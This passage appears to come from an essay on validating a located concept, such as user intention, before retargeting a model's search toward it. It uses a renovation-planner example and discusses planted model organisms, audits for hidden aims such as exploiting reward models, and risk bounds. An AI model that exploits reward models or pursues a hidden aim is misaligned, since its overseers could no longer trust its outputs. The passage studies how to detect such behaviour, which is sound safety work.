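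Planting can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that training in a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. They examined 19 models from the *Lottery* collection with the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they make likely. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool that does poorly on a damaged model might therefore do better on a healthy one.

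A concept such as "what the user intends" also differs from a planted habit in ways that better training wouldn't fix. Researchers can compare a model that has a planted habit with a copy from before they planted it, and the best results of Szablewski and colleagues generally required such a copy. There is no copy of the renovation planner that lacks only its concept of what the user intends.

Checking whether a model has recommended an Italian dish is also much easier than checking whether a plan fits everything a customer meant. Planting doesn't always provide a known answer either. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers who train a belief into a model must still rely on the usual imperfect methods to check that the model holds it.

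Finally, an auditor only has to describe the aim in words, so a team could correctly report that a model exploits reward models without having found a direction that a search could safely maximise. A trial closer to the intended use would plant two similar aims with known scoring rules, ask a team to locate one of them, and then optimise for whatever the team found. In the renovation example, one aim could be to satisfy the customer's sealed brief, and the other to get a high rating from her. Scoring the winning plans against the brief would show whether they were good without relying on anyone's opinion.

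### Asking less of the concept

If the developers can't meet this standard, they can change the plan so that a less accurate concept is enough, though each way of doing this has a drawback.

One option is to choose a less ambitious target. Wentworth, for example, prefers "user intention" to "human values". User intention is easier to test, because human values as a whole have no equivalent of the sealed briefs. But it leaves out everyone else's interests. A landlord might intend a renovation to be so unpleasant that his tenants leave, and a planner with a perfect concept of his intentions would help him. An even less ambitious target, such as "change nothing the customer didn't ask about", would be easier still to check, but it would leave the dangerous wiring in place.

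Limiting the selection strength makes a concept easier to validate, because each bit removed halves the number of tests needed. At 6.6 bits, the 30,000 tests needed would be difficult but possible to run. However, the concept then has less influence on the outcome, as Rohin Shah points out in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. If a model considers only ten plans and chooses the best, most of the outcome depends on which ten it came up with, so retargeting the choice doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

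A limited search might also lose out to unlimited ones. Another commenter argues that even an ordinary retargeted system would be at a disadvantage, because it would lack shortcuts specialised for its new goal. A chess program's rules of thumb for winning are little help if its new goal is to have as many pawns as possible. The commenter likens this to competing against a modern machine learning method with an outdated one. Someone else replies that there may not be much competition, and that systems which pursue human values inefficiently might do well enough. Both are guesses, but limiting the search would increase any disadvantage.

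The developers could also take several readings of the concept and score each plan by the lowest. Suppose each of three readings gives a high score to a bad plan once in 1,000 ordinary plans. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about the same plan only once in a billion, and the maximum risk at 20 bits is about 0.1 per cent. But if a tenth of each reading's errors are common to all three, they will be wrong together once in 10,000 plans, and the bound guarantees nothing beyond 13.3 bits. Readings of a single model, trained on similar labels, will probably share more errors than that. Using the lowest score also penalises good plans that any one reading underrates. If each reading wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good plans, independently of the others, the three together reject about 14 per cent.

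Finally, the developers could locate the concept again at intervals during training, as Wentworth suggests, so that no single reading has to stay right while the network changes, but each new reading needs its own validation. Suppose they relocate the concept 50 times, let the search make one choice with each version, and want the total risk to stay below 1 per cent. Each version can then carry a risk of only 0.02 per cent. At 6.6 bits, validating that takes 1.5 million tests per version, or 75 million in all. If people judged only the winning plans, they would still have to judge 750,000.
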